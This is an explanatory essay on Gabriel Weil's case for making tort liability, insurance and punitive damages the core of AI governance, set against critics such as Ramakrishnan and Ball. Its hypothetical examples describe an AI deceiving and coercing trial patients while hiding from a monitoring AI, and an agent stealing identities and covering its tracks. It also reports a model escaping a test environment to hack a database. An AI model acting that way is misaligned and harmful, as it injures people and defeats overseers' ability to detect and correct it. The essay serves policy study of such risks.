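# Gabriel Weil on tort liability versus ex ante AI regulation

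## What does Weil propose?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that the main way to govern advanced AI should be to make its developers pay, both for the harm their systems do and for the much larger harm those systems could have done. He teaches tort law and previously worked on climate policy at the Climate Leadership Council and the White House Council on Environmental Quality. He set out the argument in January 2024 in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024), and he still makes it. The notice for his February 2026 talk, Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), describes liability as the "central pillar" of AI governance. In October 2026, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), he proposed three changes to hold AI companies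 responsible for what their systems do.

### Some legal terms

Tort law lets people sue for money when someone wrongfully harms them, other than by breaking a contract. In an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil gives the examples of a car accident, a punch in the face and a keyed car. A plaintiff who wins normally gets compensatory damages, which are meant only to make up for the harm. Most US tort law is common law, which judges make by deciding cases and legislatures can override by statute.

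Accident victims usually have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A texting driver who hits a pedestrian is negligent, whereas a driver who took every reasonable precaution generally owes nothing. Strict liability would make the careful driver pay too, but the law applies it in only a few situations. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives two examples: rubble from a neighbour's dynamite hits you, or the neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand. Blasting is legally an "abnormally dangerous activity", an uncommon activity that stays highly risky even when people do it carefully. A closely related rule covers wild animals.

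Ex ante regulation applies before an injury occurs, whereas tort suits come after one. Prescriptive regulation specifies which precautions people must take. A speed limit, for example, binds a driver whether or not anybody gets hurt. Approval regulation requires permission in advance, as when a company may not sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. For AI, a prescriptive rule might require certain safety tests, while an approval regime would make a developer get permission before releasing a model.

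### Who gains and who bears the risk

Weil starts from the idea of a negative externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction that produced it. When a company sells a customer access to an AI model, both expect to benefit. If the model then empties the bank account of a stranger who had no part in the deal, the price the customer paid didn't reflect that risk.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, treats harm to customers as a milder problem than harm to third parties. Customers can switch to a competitor, demand compensation or stop using the product. This pressure pushes the seller towards safety, though imperfectly, because the harm may be hard to notice or switching may be expensive. Third parties cannot apply the same pressure, so Weil expects developers to spend too little on protecting them, even if their staff worry about the risks.

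The gap is widest for catastrophes. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. This is an excellent bet for the company, worth about $50 billion on average, because it can lose only what it has. Weil doesn't estimate the expected harm to the world, but a rough calculation is possible. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule. At that value, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of $80 billion, before counting future generations. This estimate is crude, since it applies an American figure to the whole world and leaves out whatever customers gain from the product. Still, the company would bear almost none of that $80 billion.

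The textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the cost pay it. In climate policy that usually means a carbon tax, which Weil used to advocate. He doesn't want an AI tax because he sees the two problems as nearly opposite. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so it is easy to tax, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. AI has no equivalent of the ton, since two models of the same size may differ enormously in how dangerous they are. But when an AI system injures someone, the victim may be able to find out whose system it was. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) concludes that lawsuits suit this kind of risk better than a tax does.

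The claim about tracing is the weaker half of that comparison. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that if a criminal steals someone's bank login with an AI system's help, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Weil himself says only that AI harms are traceable "though not perfectly so".

Weil accepts that AI development also has benefits that developers don't capture. But he regards excusing developers from paying for some of the harm they cause, to make up for this, as a badly aimed subsidy, because it rewards risky and careful developers alike. If some kinds of AI work deserve public support, he would rather the government fund them directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and leave developers responsible for their own risks.

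### Strict liability, insurance and punitive damages

Weil's proposal has three parts, one of which is strict liability. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat training and deploying certain advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. These are systems with unpredictable capabilities and goals that their makers can't reliably control. Victims would then have to show that the system caused the harm, but wouldn't have to identify an established precaution that the developer had skipped, as they would in a negligence claim.

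Several companies will often have contributed to the system. One might train a large model, another fine-tune it (train it further for a particular job) and a third sell the result. Weil told AXRP that a court would ask whether each company's own step was abnormally dangerous. If so, that company would be strictly liable. If not, the plaintiff would have to prove that it had been negligent. In most states the victim could collect the full award from any one of the liable companies, which could then seek the others' shares from them.

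Developers would also have to carry liability insurance, and the required coverage would increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the model.

The remaining part of the proposal, and the most unusual, is a new use for punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensatory damages to punish or deter. Current law generally reserves them for defendants who acted with malice or recklessness. Weil would allow them without either when a system that did modest harm had also exposed the public to a catastrophe too large for any court award to cover. In the 2024 paper, Weil suggests putting some of the money into an AI safety fund instead of giving all of it to the plaintiffs.

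### Where compensatory damages run out

Strict liability alone would not deter the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If a developer's assets and insurance total $50 billion, an accident that does $60 billion of damage bankrupts it, and so does one that does $6 trillion. The developer therefore has no financial reason to spend money on reducing the larger accident to the smaller one. An even larger disaster might leave no working courts in which to sue, and human extinction would leave no plaintiffs.

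Weil calls such dangers uninsurable risks. The threshold for them is unsettled. He told AXRP that, as he understood it, the largest insurance policies cover around $10 billion, or roughly 1,000 deaths at $10 million a life. His paper sets the threshold at $1 trillion, a hundred times higher. Under that threshold, a $300 billion disaster counts as one that compensatory damages can handle, even though it would far exceed any policy on the market.

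In the interview, Weil suggests starting at the low end and letting developers prove they can insure for more. A company that bought $100 billion of insurance would raise its own threshold to that amount. Compensatory damages would deal with possible harms below the threshold, and punitive damages would account for the risk of harms above it. He says the true limit of insurability is an open question that needs work before the scheme is fully ready to use.

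Nobody can collect damages after an uninsurable catastrophe, so Weil proposes collecting them beforehand, when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that shows it could easily have done far worse. He calls these cases near misses or warning shots.

### The clinical trial

Weil's standard example is an AI system that a company puts in charge of a clinical trial for a risky new drug. When the system has trouble recruiting participants honestly, it deceives and coerces patients into taking part instead of reporting the problem to the people overseeing the trial. It hides what it is doing, even from a less capable AI system assigned to monitor it. The drug makes the patients very ill, and they sue.

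The system was misaligned, meaning that it did not do what the company deploying it intended. In a sense everyone got lucky. Perhaps the system's only goal was to finish this one trial, or it understood its situation poorly. A system with broader goals might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something much worse. The company could not have been sure beforehand which kind it had.

In Weil's example, 100 patients have each suffered $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The punitive award is therefore 0.2% of $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Split equally, it gives each patient $20 million on top of the original $100,000. The defendants owe $2.01 billion in total, compared with $10 million under strict liability alone.

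Weil wants the award to reflect the risk the company took when it deployed the system, so the 0.2% is an estimate of what a reasonable person in the company's position would have thought at that time. The risk that remains after the trial has gone wrong may be close to zero, because the company will presumably withdraw the system.

In real cases the victims will not all be alike. For these, Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive award:

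S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm, $2 billion in the example. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct, so the first fraction is the plaintiff's share of that total. The second fraction adjusts for how closely this kind of injury is tied to the catastrophe. EP is an elasticity. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury would also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they would cut that risk by only a tenth. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms. In the clinical trial, every patient suffered the same injury for the same reason, so the second fraction is 1 and each patient gets a hundredth of N. If the same system had also hurt someone through a simple dosing error, that person's share would be smaller, because preventing dosing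 errors does little to prevent deception.

The formula gives developers a reason to work on the catastrophic risk itself. If the company had halved the number of injured patients without making the system any less deceptive, its compensatory damages would have dropped to $5 million, but it would still have owed $2 billion in punitive damages, now split among 50 people. Halving the chance of catastrophe would have saved it $1 billion.

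The worked example overlooks the possibility that a near miss never happens. A developer deciding whether to deploy considers the damages it can expect to pay. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that the system would fail in this visible, compensable way, a $2 billion award would add $200 million to the developer's expected liability, a tenth of the risk that it is imposing on everyone else. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference. The formula produces that figure if CT is the harm expected in advance, which is $1 million at one-in-ten odds, but not if the jury adds up the harm that the system actually did, which is the shortcut Weil recommends. The $2 billion award is therefore right only where some near miss was close to certain. At lower odds, the correct award can soon exceed the $10 billion or so that insurers will cover.

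### Centrepiece and supplement

Most people who write about AI policy think tort law should play some role, but they disagree about how large that role can be. Van der Merwe and colleagues call it "important, albeit subsidiary". They want tort law to fill in until proper regulation arrives and to support it afterwards, and they would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. Weil wrote his *Centerpiece* article as a reply to them, arguing that liability is instead the "ideal centerpiece" and that other policies should fill its gaps.

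In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil sees "some scope for regulatory approaches" but would reduce risk mainly through tort liability, by making developers pay for the damage they cause and the uninsurable risks they create. He told AXRP that some required safety measures might well be worth having, provided that they don't displace tort claims. He objects to relying entirely on such measures.

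## Why does Weil prefer liability when safe methods are unknown?

Weil objects to relying on safety rules mainly because nobody yet knows what the rules should require. Engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely, so a regulator can write that knowledge into rules. But Weil argues that no set of rules for AI would ensure safety at every level of capability, short of a worldwide ban on building models above some threshold.

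### What a regulator would have to know

To write a good rule, a regulator has to estimate how large a risk is, how much a precaution would reduce it, and what the precaution would cost. Suppose an official is deciding whether to make a developer hold back a model for six months, until researchers have better tools for inspecting its inner workings. The delay might halve the chance of a disaster or make no difference, and the official has little way of telling which. The developer's staff may be unsure too, but they know the system best. If they expected to owe $2 billion for the risk and thought the delay would halve it, they would wait, provided waiting cost less than $1 billion. Nobody in government would need to know either figure. Weil told AXRP that the key advantage of liability is that it gives the job of finding precautions to the companies, where most of the expertise is.

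This works best for compensatory damages, because the harm determines the amount owed. For punitive damages, a jury has to estimate how risky the system was with its precautions in place, though it does not have to choose those precautions. A developer that halved the risk by waiting would save its $1 billion only if the jury recognised the improvement.

Weil accepts that any attempt to reduce AI risk, even a subsidy or a charity's grant, depends on some estimate of how large that risk is. But a jury would make its estimate after seeing how a particular system had failed, whereas a regulator has to act earlier and with less evidence. He prefers lawsuits to an AI tax for the same reason. Weil told AXRP that if officials could measure a model's danger at release, they could tax each model by the right amount, but they could also simply decide which models to allow.

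He also thinks liability needs less political agreement. Safety rules impose costs immediately, so legislators won't accept them until they agree about the danger. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI is an imminent threat to human survival, and Weil expects rules that emerge from this dispute to be either too weak or needlessly strict. Under liability, companies pay for the injuries that plaintiffs prove, regardless of what anyone predicted. This argument is persuasive for ordinary injuries, but a punitive award for a catastrophe that did not happen would bring the same dispute into court. Weil conceded on AXRP that disagreement makes his scheme hard to implement, though he believes even a rough version would reduce the risk considerably.

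Finally, a company that has complied with a rule or obtained an approval has little reason to do more. Weil grants that some rules are clearly worth having, but he expects developers to follow those anyway if they know they will pay for accidents. He is more concerned with precautions that nobody has invented yet. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who would give tort law a smaller role, agree with him that it can adapt to new technology faster than regulation and that regulators will probably know less than the companies they oversee.

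### Strict liability or negligence?

Weil thinks ordinary negligence law would do little to encourage new precautions, because courts judge reasonable care narrowly. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It generally doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the danger, or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers similarly. They would ask whether a developer used well-established safety techniques, not whether it should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling it. A developer that had used all the established techniques would not be liable for harm from the remaining risk, so it would have no legal reason to look for better techniques.

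Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals strangers' identities and covers its tracks, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. To win a negligence claim against the developer, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the theft, which they may not be able to do.

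Weil overstates what van der Merwe and colleagues concede when he says they accept that only strict liability rewards new safety work. They write that strict liability provides "especially clear incentives" to go beyond what regulation requires, but that negligence liability can too. A court may find a company careless for ignoring a standard that most of its industry follows, even if no regulation demands it. This would push a lagging company to catch up with its competitors. It would give less incentive to the company with the best safety practices, which has nobody to catch up with, so Weil's point still holds in the case that matters most to him.

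Weil repeated the argument in a July 2026 manuscript. Ramakrishnan disputes it in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who co-wrote the 2024 article with van der Merwe, points out that courts can find an activity negligent in itself, however carefully the defendant carried it out. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan doubts that a jury would excuse a developer for releasing a dangerous model on the grounds that nobody could have predicted or prevented its behaviour. He found no case in which an AI developer had tried that defence.

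The drug case shows that courts can ask the question Weil says they avoid, but its standard would be hard to meet for AI, because a useful general-purpose model will rarely be too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's answer is most convincing when the danger is large and obvious, and less so for a model that helps millions of people but carries a tiny chance of catastrophe.

The two also disagree about causation. A plaintiff who proves that a developer skipped a safety test must normally also show that the test would have prevented her injury. Weil thinks this will often be impossible, because nobody can trace the cause through the model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed such requirements before. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for instance, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. He would also let juries infer negligence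 from the model's behaviour alone if the same behaviour by a human would be a crime or a deliberate wrong. The phishing victims could then win without naming a missing precaution, but the developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

### When the company cannot pay

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence may deter the largest disasters better than strict liability. Strict liability gives a developer little reason to limit a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. Under negligence, a developer that takes extra care might persuade a jury that it owes nothing.

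He illustrates this with a developer worth $5 billion whose model could do $200 billion of damage. Spending $10 million on safety leaves a 1% chance of the disaster, $50 million leaves 0.5%, and $200 million leaves 0.1%. He doesn't calculate the company's total expected cost for each option. Under strict liability alone, it would be the safety spending plus the chance of disaster multiplied by the company's $5 billion. Weil's punitive damages would add the chance of disaster multiplied by $200 billion, if a near miss were certain to happen and the jury estimated the risk correctly.

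| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Company's cost, strict liability alone | Company's cost with Weil's punitive damages | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,060 million | $2,010 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,075 million | $1,050 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $405 million | $400 million |

Society is best off if the company spends $200 million, but under strict liability alone the company does best by spending $10 million. Negligence improves on this, though by less than Ramakrishnan suggests. If spending $50 million were enough to satisfy a jury, the company would spend that and owe no damages, because $50 million is less than the $60 million in the first row. It would never spend $200 million, because at a 1% risk liability costs it at most $50 million on average.

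With Weil's punitive damages, the $200 million option becomes the cheapest for the company as well. This holds even if the near miss is not certain, as long as its probability is above about one in six. So the objection applies to strict liability alone, not to Weil's full proposal. But a legislature that adopted his strict liability without his punitive damages could leave the public less protected against the worst disasters than negligence law would.

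### Product liability

Product liability, the law of defective goods, is often not strict when the defect is in a product's design, although lawyers often describe it that way. The policy writer Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that an influential guide for judges moved these cases in 1998 towards weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence. Under that guide, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. If nobody knows how to build a safer model that is equally capable, the plaintiff may have no such design to point to.

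Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as consumers would expect. Ramakrishnan says this is arguably the only truly strict test for design defects. It would suit a case in which a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, because the plaintiff wouldn't have to describe a better chatbot. But product liability applies only when a company sells or distributes something, and it is unsettled whether software counts as a product. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database. OpenAI had not sold that company anything, so the company would have to base its claim on some other part of tort law.

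### Would developers stop looking for risks?

Weil relies on developers to discover dangers that regulators can't see, but Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages them from looking. A worrying test result can help a plaintiff prove that a model caused an injury. It can also show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages even under current law. In a negligence case, thorough testing at least helps to show that the company took care, but that is no defence under strict liability.

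Strict liability may also favour releases that are hard to trace. A developer can keep a model on its own servers and log how people use it, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) so that anyone can run a copy. If it publishes the weights, victims of a cyberattack would find it much harder to prove that the attacker had used its model. Publishing might therefore reduce the developer's liability while increasing the danger. Under negligence, a jury could at least hold the decision to publish against the developer.

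A company that expects victims to trace their injuries back to it has good reason to find the fault first. Not knowing about a fault benefits the company mainly when the harm would be difficult to trace, but keeping a known fault secret can benefit it in either case. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that strict liability might help with this problem, because under negligence a company's own safety records can become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan now thinks strict liability would solve only part of the problem at best and might make it worse.

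In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that regulation might be premature, partly because people understood so little about AI safety. In 2026 he says that understanding is still at an early stage but that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging. He now wants the law to make developers investigate their risks, with independent experts or officials checking that they do. Weil's objection to prescriptive rules is much weaker against this kind of requirement, because officials can demand an investigation without knowing which precautions work.

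### The cost to useful AI

Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could discourage valuable work, because developers would pay for the harm they cause without collecting all the benefits. Weil's hypothetical bet, with its one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, illustrates this. The expected loss of $80 billion exceeds the expected gain of $50 billion, but that gain counts only the company's profit. Suppose success, at the same 50% odds, also gave customers and others $100 billion of value that the company couldn't charge for. The total expected benefit would then be $100 billion, which is $20 billion more than the expected loss. A company that had to bear the full $80 billion would still refuse the bet. Counting the value of future generations could easily make the expected loss exceed the benefit again.

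Weil's remedy is to subsidise valuable AI work separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy to the company would not change its decisions about particular uses. Suppose a user asks a model what dose of a common medicine is safe. If the developer is liable whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it has a reason to make the model refuse, however large its subsidy. Only a subsidy for answering that sort of question would help, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could run such a scheme. Weil would apply strict liability only to certain advanced systems, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the same skill at finding software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders.

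Weil also argues that, for the same reduction in risk, regulation would hold back innovation at least as much as liability would, since regulators would inevitably make some rules too strict and others too lax. The prediction is plausible, but he doesn't test it. Ramakrishnan cites some evidence for Weil's critics, research finding that the American vaccine market revived after Congress shielded manufacturers from liability. But regulators had an established way to test vaccines before approving them, and Weil's argument starts from the premise that they have none for AI.

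Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, makes the innovation objection more precise with an economic model, described in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026). In the model, AI companies sell the same service to ordinary users, to attackers and to the people defending against them. When the companies must compensate victims, the victims put less effort into defending themselves, and attackers profit more. Liability can also price out some ordinary users. Gans finds that when the market has a single seller and access to AI for cybersecurity is fixed, partial liability can be worthwhile but full liability never is, provided the service is worth offering at all.

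Gans also finds that liability becomes redundant if the law requires every company to install guardrails that block attacks without hindering productive users. This fits Weil's view that rules work when people know which precaution to require. However, the model is about deliberate misuse, so we can learn little from it about a system that causes harm on its own initiative.

Ball worries more broadly that exposing software companies to tort liability could bring the industry's growth to "a dramatic halt". They have largely avoided it, partly through contracts in which customers accept the product as it is. For businesses that use AI agents, he suggests that AI systems negotiate contracts dividing the risk between developer and customer. Developers that took part would be shielded from tort claims. The contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but bystanders, whom Weil most wants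 to protect, would have no say in the terms.

Ball doesn't intend the contracts to deal with catastrophes. He doubts that liability alone would do much about them either, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. Weil's punitive damages would make those costs harder to ignore, but only for managers who expect a near miss.

### Can juries price a catastrophe that never happened?

Van der Merwe and colleagues also question whether judges and juries have the technical knowledge for these cases. Weil answers that strict liability simplifies part of the job, because courts don't have to decide what reasonable care requires of an AI developer. Estimating punitive damages would be harder. Each side would call experts on how likely a catastrophe had been, and jurors would decide whom to believe, as they do in other technical cases. Plaintiffs may struggle to find those experts. Ramakrishnan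 points out that former employees of the AI companies founded many of the leading independent testing organisations, which still rely on the companies for access to models.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a formula for punitive damages that would give juries less discretion. Damages would rise with the number of items an accident matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil told AXRP that the formula seemed fairly arbitrary, and that many of the items aren't yes-or-no questions, so juries would still have to use their judgement. He would welcome a formula with inputs that juries could easily estimate, but he doesn't think anyone can write a good one yet.

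Weil thinks random jury errors matter little as long as juries don't consistently lean one way, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. Meeting that condition takes more than equal numbers of overestimates and underestimates. In his clinical-trial example, the correct punitive award is $2 billion. Jurors who put the risk ten times too low would award $200 million, and jurors who put it ten times too high would award $20 billion. If the two mistakes were equally common, the average award would be about $10 billion, five times too much. If the company had only $5 billion, it could not pay the larger award in full, and its average payment would fall to $2.6 billion.

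## What work does Weil leave to regulation?

Weil would accept a lot of regulation as long as people can still sue. A new safety law can endanger that right even if it doesn't mention lawsuits, because judges sometimes conclude that a federal regulatory scheme has preempted, or displaced, state tort law, either because the two conflict or because the scheme seems to cover the whole subject. Weil told AXRP that this would be "a really bad outcome" but easy to avoid. Legislators can add a savings clause, which states that the new law leaves existing claims in place.

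Official standards can make lawsuits work better. Suppose the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, publishes guidelines for testing AI models and a developer ignores them. A plaintiff suing for negligence could offer this as evidence of carelessness, though the jury might disagree. If the law had required the tests, skipping them would automatically count as negligence, a rule known as negligence per se. Official evaluations could also help a jury set punitive damages. A developer that released a model after official evaluators had flagged it as dangerous would struggle to argue that the risk of catastrophe was tiny.

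### Disclosure, insurance and safe harbors

In 2025 a draft report by experts advising California's governor on advanced AI recommended disclosure and outside evaluation. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, supported both but argued that they would achieve little alone. A business that knows how risky a model is can negotiate with the developer over who will pay if something goes wrong, and good records help a court later, but neither gives the developer much reason to protect third parties. The draft had suggested that independent risk assessments could have changed the incentives of fossil fuel companies. Weil and Arnold reply that climate science has been reasonably clear for decades and that this hasn't been nearly enough to change them. Assessments might have strengthened the case for a carbon price, which would have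 changed the companies' incentives directly.

They make a similar point about insurance, which the draft implied could make companies take account of the harm they do to others. But a company that doesn't expect to lose a lawsuit has no reason to insure against one. A state could force it to buy a policy anyway, but if the law blocked most claims, the insurer would rarely have to pay, and the premium would depend little on how dangerous the model was.

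Some commentators wanted to go further and offer a safe harbor, meaning protection from tort claims for companies that meet stated requirements. Weil and Arnold object that nobody knows how large the risks are or how well the precautions work. Under a safe harbor, a company that had published its safety policies and passed an outside check would have much less reason to do more. They also point out that negligence law already lets a company offer its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, though such evidence would help it little under the strict liability Weil wants.

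Weil and Arnold allow some limits on lawsuits. They think developers, users and the businesses between them should be largely free to divide or waive liability by contract, though not at the expense of people outside the contract. They also think limits on liability may be justified in fields such as healthcare, where patients often come to harm even when everyone has been careful.

In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) gives the best reason for a safe harbor, which is that a company with immunity can, in principle, be fully open about its practices. Weil and Arnold don't address this argument in their comments, even though lawsuits may discourage developers from looking for risks.

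### Ball's private regulators

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball sets out a detailed safe harbor. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers about once a year. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer could not be sued in tort when someone else misused its model.

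Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. If a fraudster cheats people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. He also imagines a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and doubts that a "cognition industry" would last long if the water's sellers were liable for everything the drinkers later did.

A developer would lose the protection by being reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection wouldn't cover the developer's own use of a model, so the victims could sue if a model escaped from internal testing and defrauded people. People could also still sue under statutes such as consumer protection laws. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the full protection to smaller incidents, for example those with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that level, courts might presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the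 victims proved otherwise, or the developer might get no protection.

In a 2025 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil criticised SB 813, a California bill based on the same idea. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, had backed the bill. Weil doesn't much mind if users choose a certified product and give up their right to sue, because they can pick a certifier they trust, but bystanders don't get that choice. He expects certifiers to compete for developers' business by offering the weakest standards that customers will tolerate. A buyer of a self-driving car, for example, may prefer one that protects its passengers at the expense of pedestrians.

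Ball anticipates this race to the bottom. If the commission revoked a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer that the certifier had approved would lose its protection, so careful developers would have reason to avoid lax certifiers. But the commission would have to recognise that a certifier was lax. Weil points out that if officials could measure safety directly, they could enforce a standard themselves, and if nobody could measure it, they couldn't judge the certifiers either. The certification model works only between these two extremes, and he sees no strong evidence that AI falls there.

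Weil's objection applies only partly to Ball's version. When an AI agent steals identities on its own initiative while working for an innocent user, nobody has misused it in the ordinary sense, so the victims could probably still sue. But if a terrorist used a certified model to build a weapon, the victims would lose their ordinary negligence claims unless legislators had adopted one of Ball's limits. Weil also treats misuse more leniently than misalignment. State bills he helped write create no new liability for misuse, though they leave negligence claims available. He could accept certification if the liability shield covered only claims by users and uncertified companies faced strict liability, or if the law required certification and offered no shield.

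### Who decides how much insurance?

The insurance requirement is the largest piece of regulation in Weil's plan, and only a legislature could impose it. A regulator would set the required coverage by estimating the worst harm a model could do, and an insurer would decide whether to offer that coverage and at what price. Weil told AXRP that he trusts this more than a yes-or-no licence, because if a developer can pay for insurance against the worst outcomes and still expects a profit, that is a fairly good sign that the model's benefits exceed its risks.

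Insurers could also influence how developers work. They might refuse to cover a developer that didn't take certain precautions, or lower the premium for one that demonstrated a safeguard the insurer hadn't thought of.

Weil also uses insurance to answer the objection that liability deters only people who believe they may have to pay. His example was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who didn't take the risk of human extinction seriously. Weil expects an insurer to be more cautious because it loses money if it underestimates risks. The developer also has to pay the premium before anything goes wrong.

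An insurance requirement works less well for the companies and disasters that matter most. A company as rich as Google or Meta could meet a $10 billion requirement by insuring itself, without persuading any insurer. An insurer also can't lose more than the policy limit. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage and the policy covers $10 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion for society but only $10 million for the insurer, so the premium would reflect about a hundredth of the expected harm. Punitive damages after a near miss could make up some of the difference, but only if the policy covered them.

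To set the insurance requirement, regulators would also have to estimate risk in advance, which Weil regards as a weakness of an AI tax. Their estimate would be easier here, because they would need to judge only how bad the worst outcome could be. Insurers would judge how likely it was, and developers would choose the precautions. But if the largest available policies are around $10 billion, as Weil understood, a $500 billion requirement would amount to a ban for almost every developer. A $10 billion requirement would give insurers no financial stake in losses above that amount. For the most dangerous models, choosing the amount therefore comes close to deciding whether to allow them. Weil admits that the requirement is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and ex ante regulation, though he says liability remains the main mechanism.

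### The nuclear precedent

Congress combined liability, insurance and regulation for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act limited how much a nuclear operator could owe after an accident and required it to carry insurance up to that limit. The public bore the risk of anything larger. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested the act as a possible model for AI, but Weil rejects it. He argues that limiting liability does less damage where regulators already know how to make a technology safe, but he wants AI developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst accidents.

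In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, defends the nuclear approach. He would make the developer strictly liable, up to a cap, for accidents that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable, and the developer would have to insure. Bankruptcy already caps what victims can collect. If a developer worth $5 billion had to insure against $100 billion of liability, victims could collect far more than if it had unlimited liability and no insurance. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers more careful.

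He also expects insurers to do some of a regulator's work. American nuclear insurers pool their money and send specialist engineers to inspect plants. AI insurers would probably have to pool theirs too. They would then have no competitors to benefit from their spending, so they could afford to fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. The nuclear industry also has a self-regulatory body, which once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by passing on warnings that had been ignored.

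Trout's historical comparison is more convincing than Weil's. Weil contrasts AI with a nuclear industry that has decades of experience, but Congress passed the act when commercial nuclear power had barely begun, and Trout thinks its risks were then about as large and uncertain as AI's are now. Weil makes the stronger argument about the cap, because delaying a release is sometimes the right precaution, and less activity may then be what society needs. Trout would make developers pay for the harm done in a near miss, but he doesn't propose an additional award for the catastrophe that nearly happened. He would leave losses too large to insure to a government scheme, and he says liability and insurance can't fully replace regulation.

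### Where Weil says liability fails

Weil describes himself as "probably as optimistic as anyone" about liability, but *The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) lists several problems that liability can't solve. One is a catastrophe with no near miss before it. Developers would be careful if they merely thought a near miss likely, even if none ever happened. But if they and their insurers are confident that a system will either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, the threat of punitive damages won't make them more careful. Weil told AXRP that even a very capable system might be short-sighted enough to get caught, or might try to seize control and fail. He doesn't know how often to expect this. Where near misses are unlikely, he would turn to "other policy tools", but he doesn't specify them, which is a serious gap in his plan.

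Developers might also prevent the small failures without reducing the large risk. Weil calls this "Goodharting", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. For example, a company could avoid lawsuits from customers by letting only its own staff use its most powerful model, but the model would be just as dangerous. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Weil suggests requiring insurance before a company uses such a model internally, or even before it trains one. He adds that internal use can produce near misses too. The OpenAI model that broke into another company's database, for instance, had escaped from a test.

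Companies have too little reason to pay for safety research, because rivals can usually copy what one developer discovers. Liability helps somewhat, because a discovery reduces the damages the developer expects to owe, but it doesn't reward the developer for the benefit to everyone else. Weil would add prizes and public subsidies, and he sees a continuing role for philanthropy. He also thinks exemptions from antitrust law may be justified to reduce the pressure on companies to race each other.

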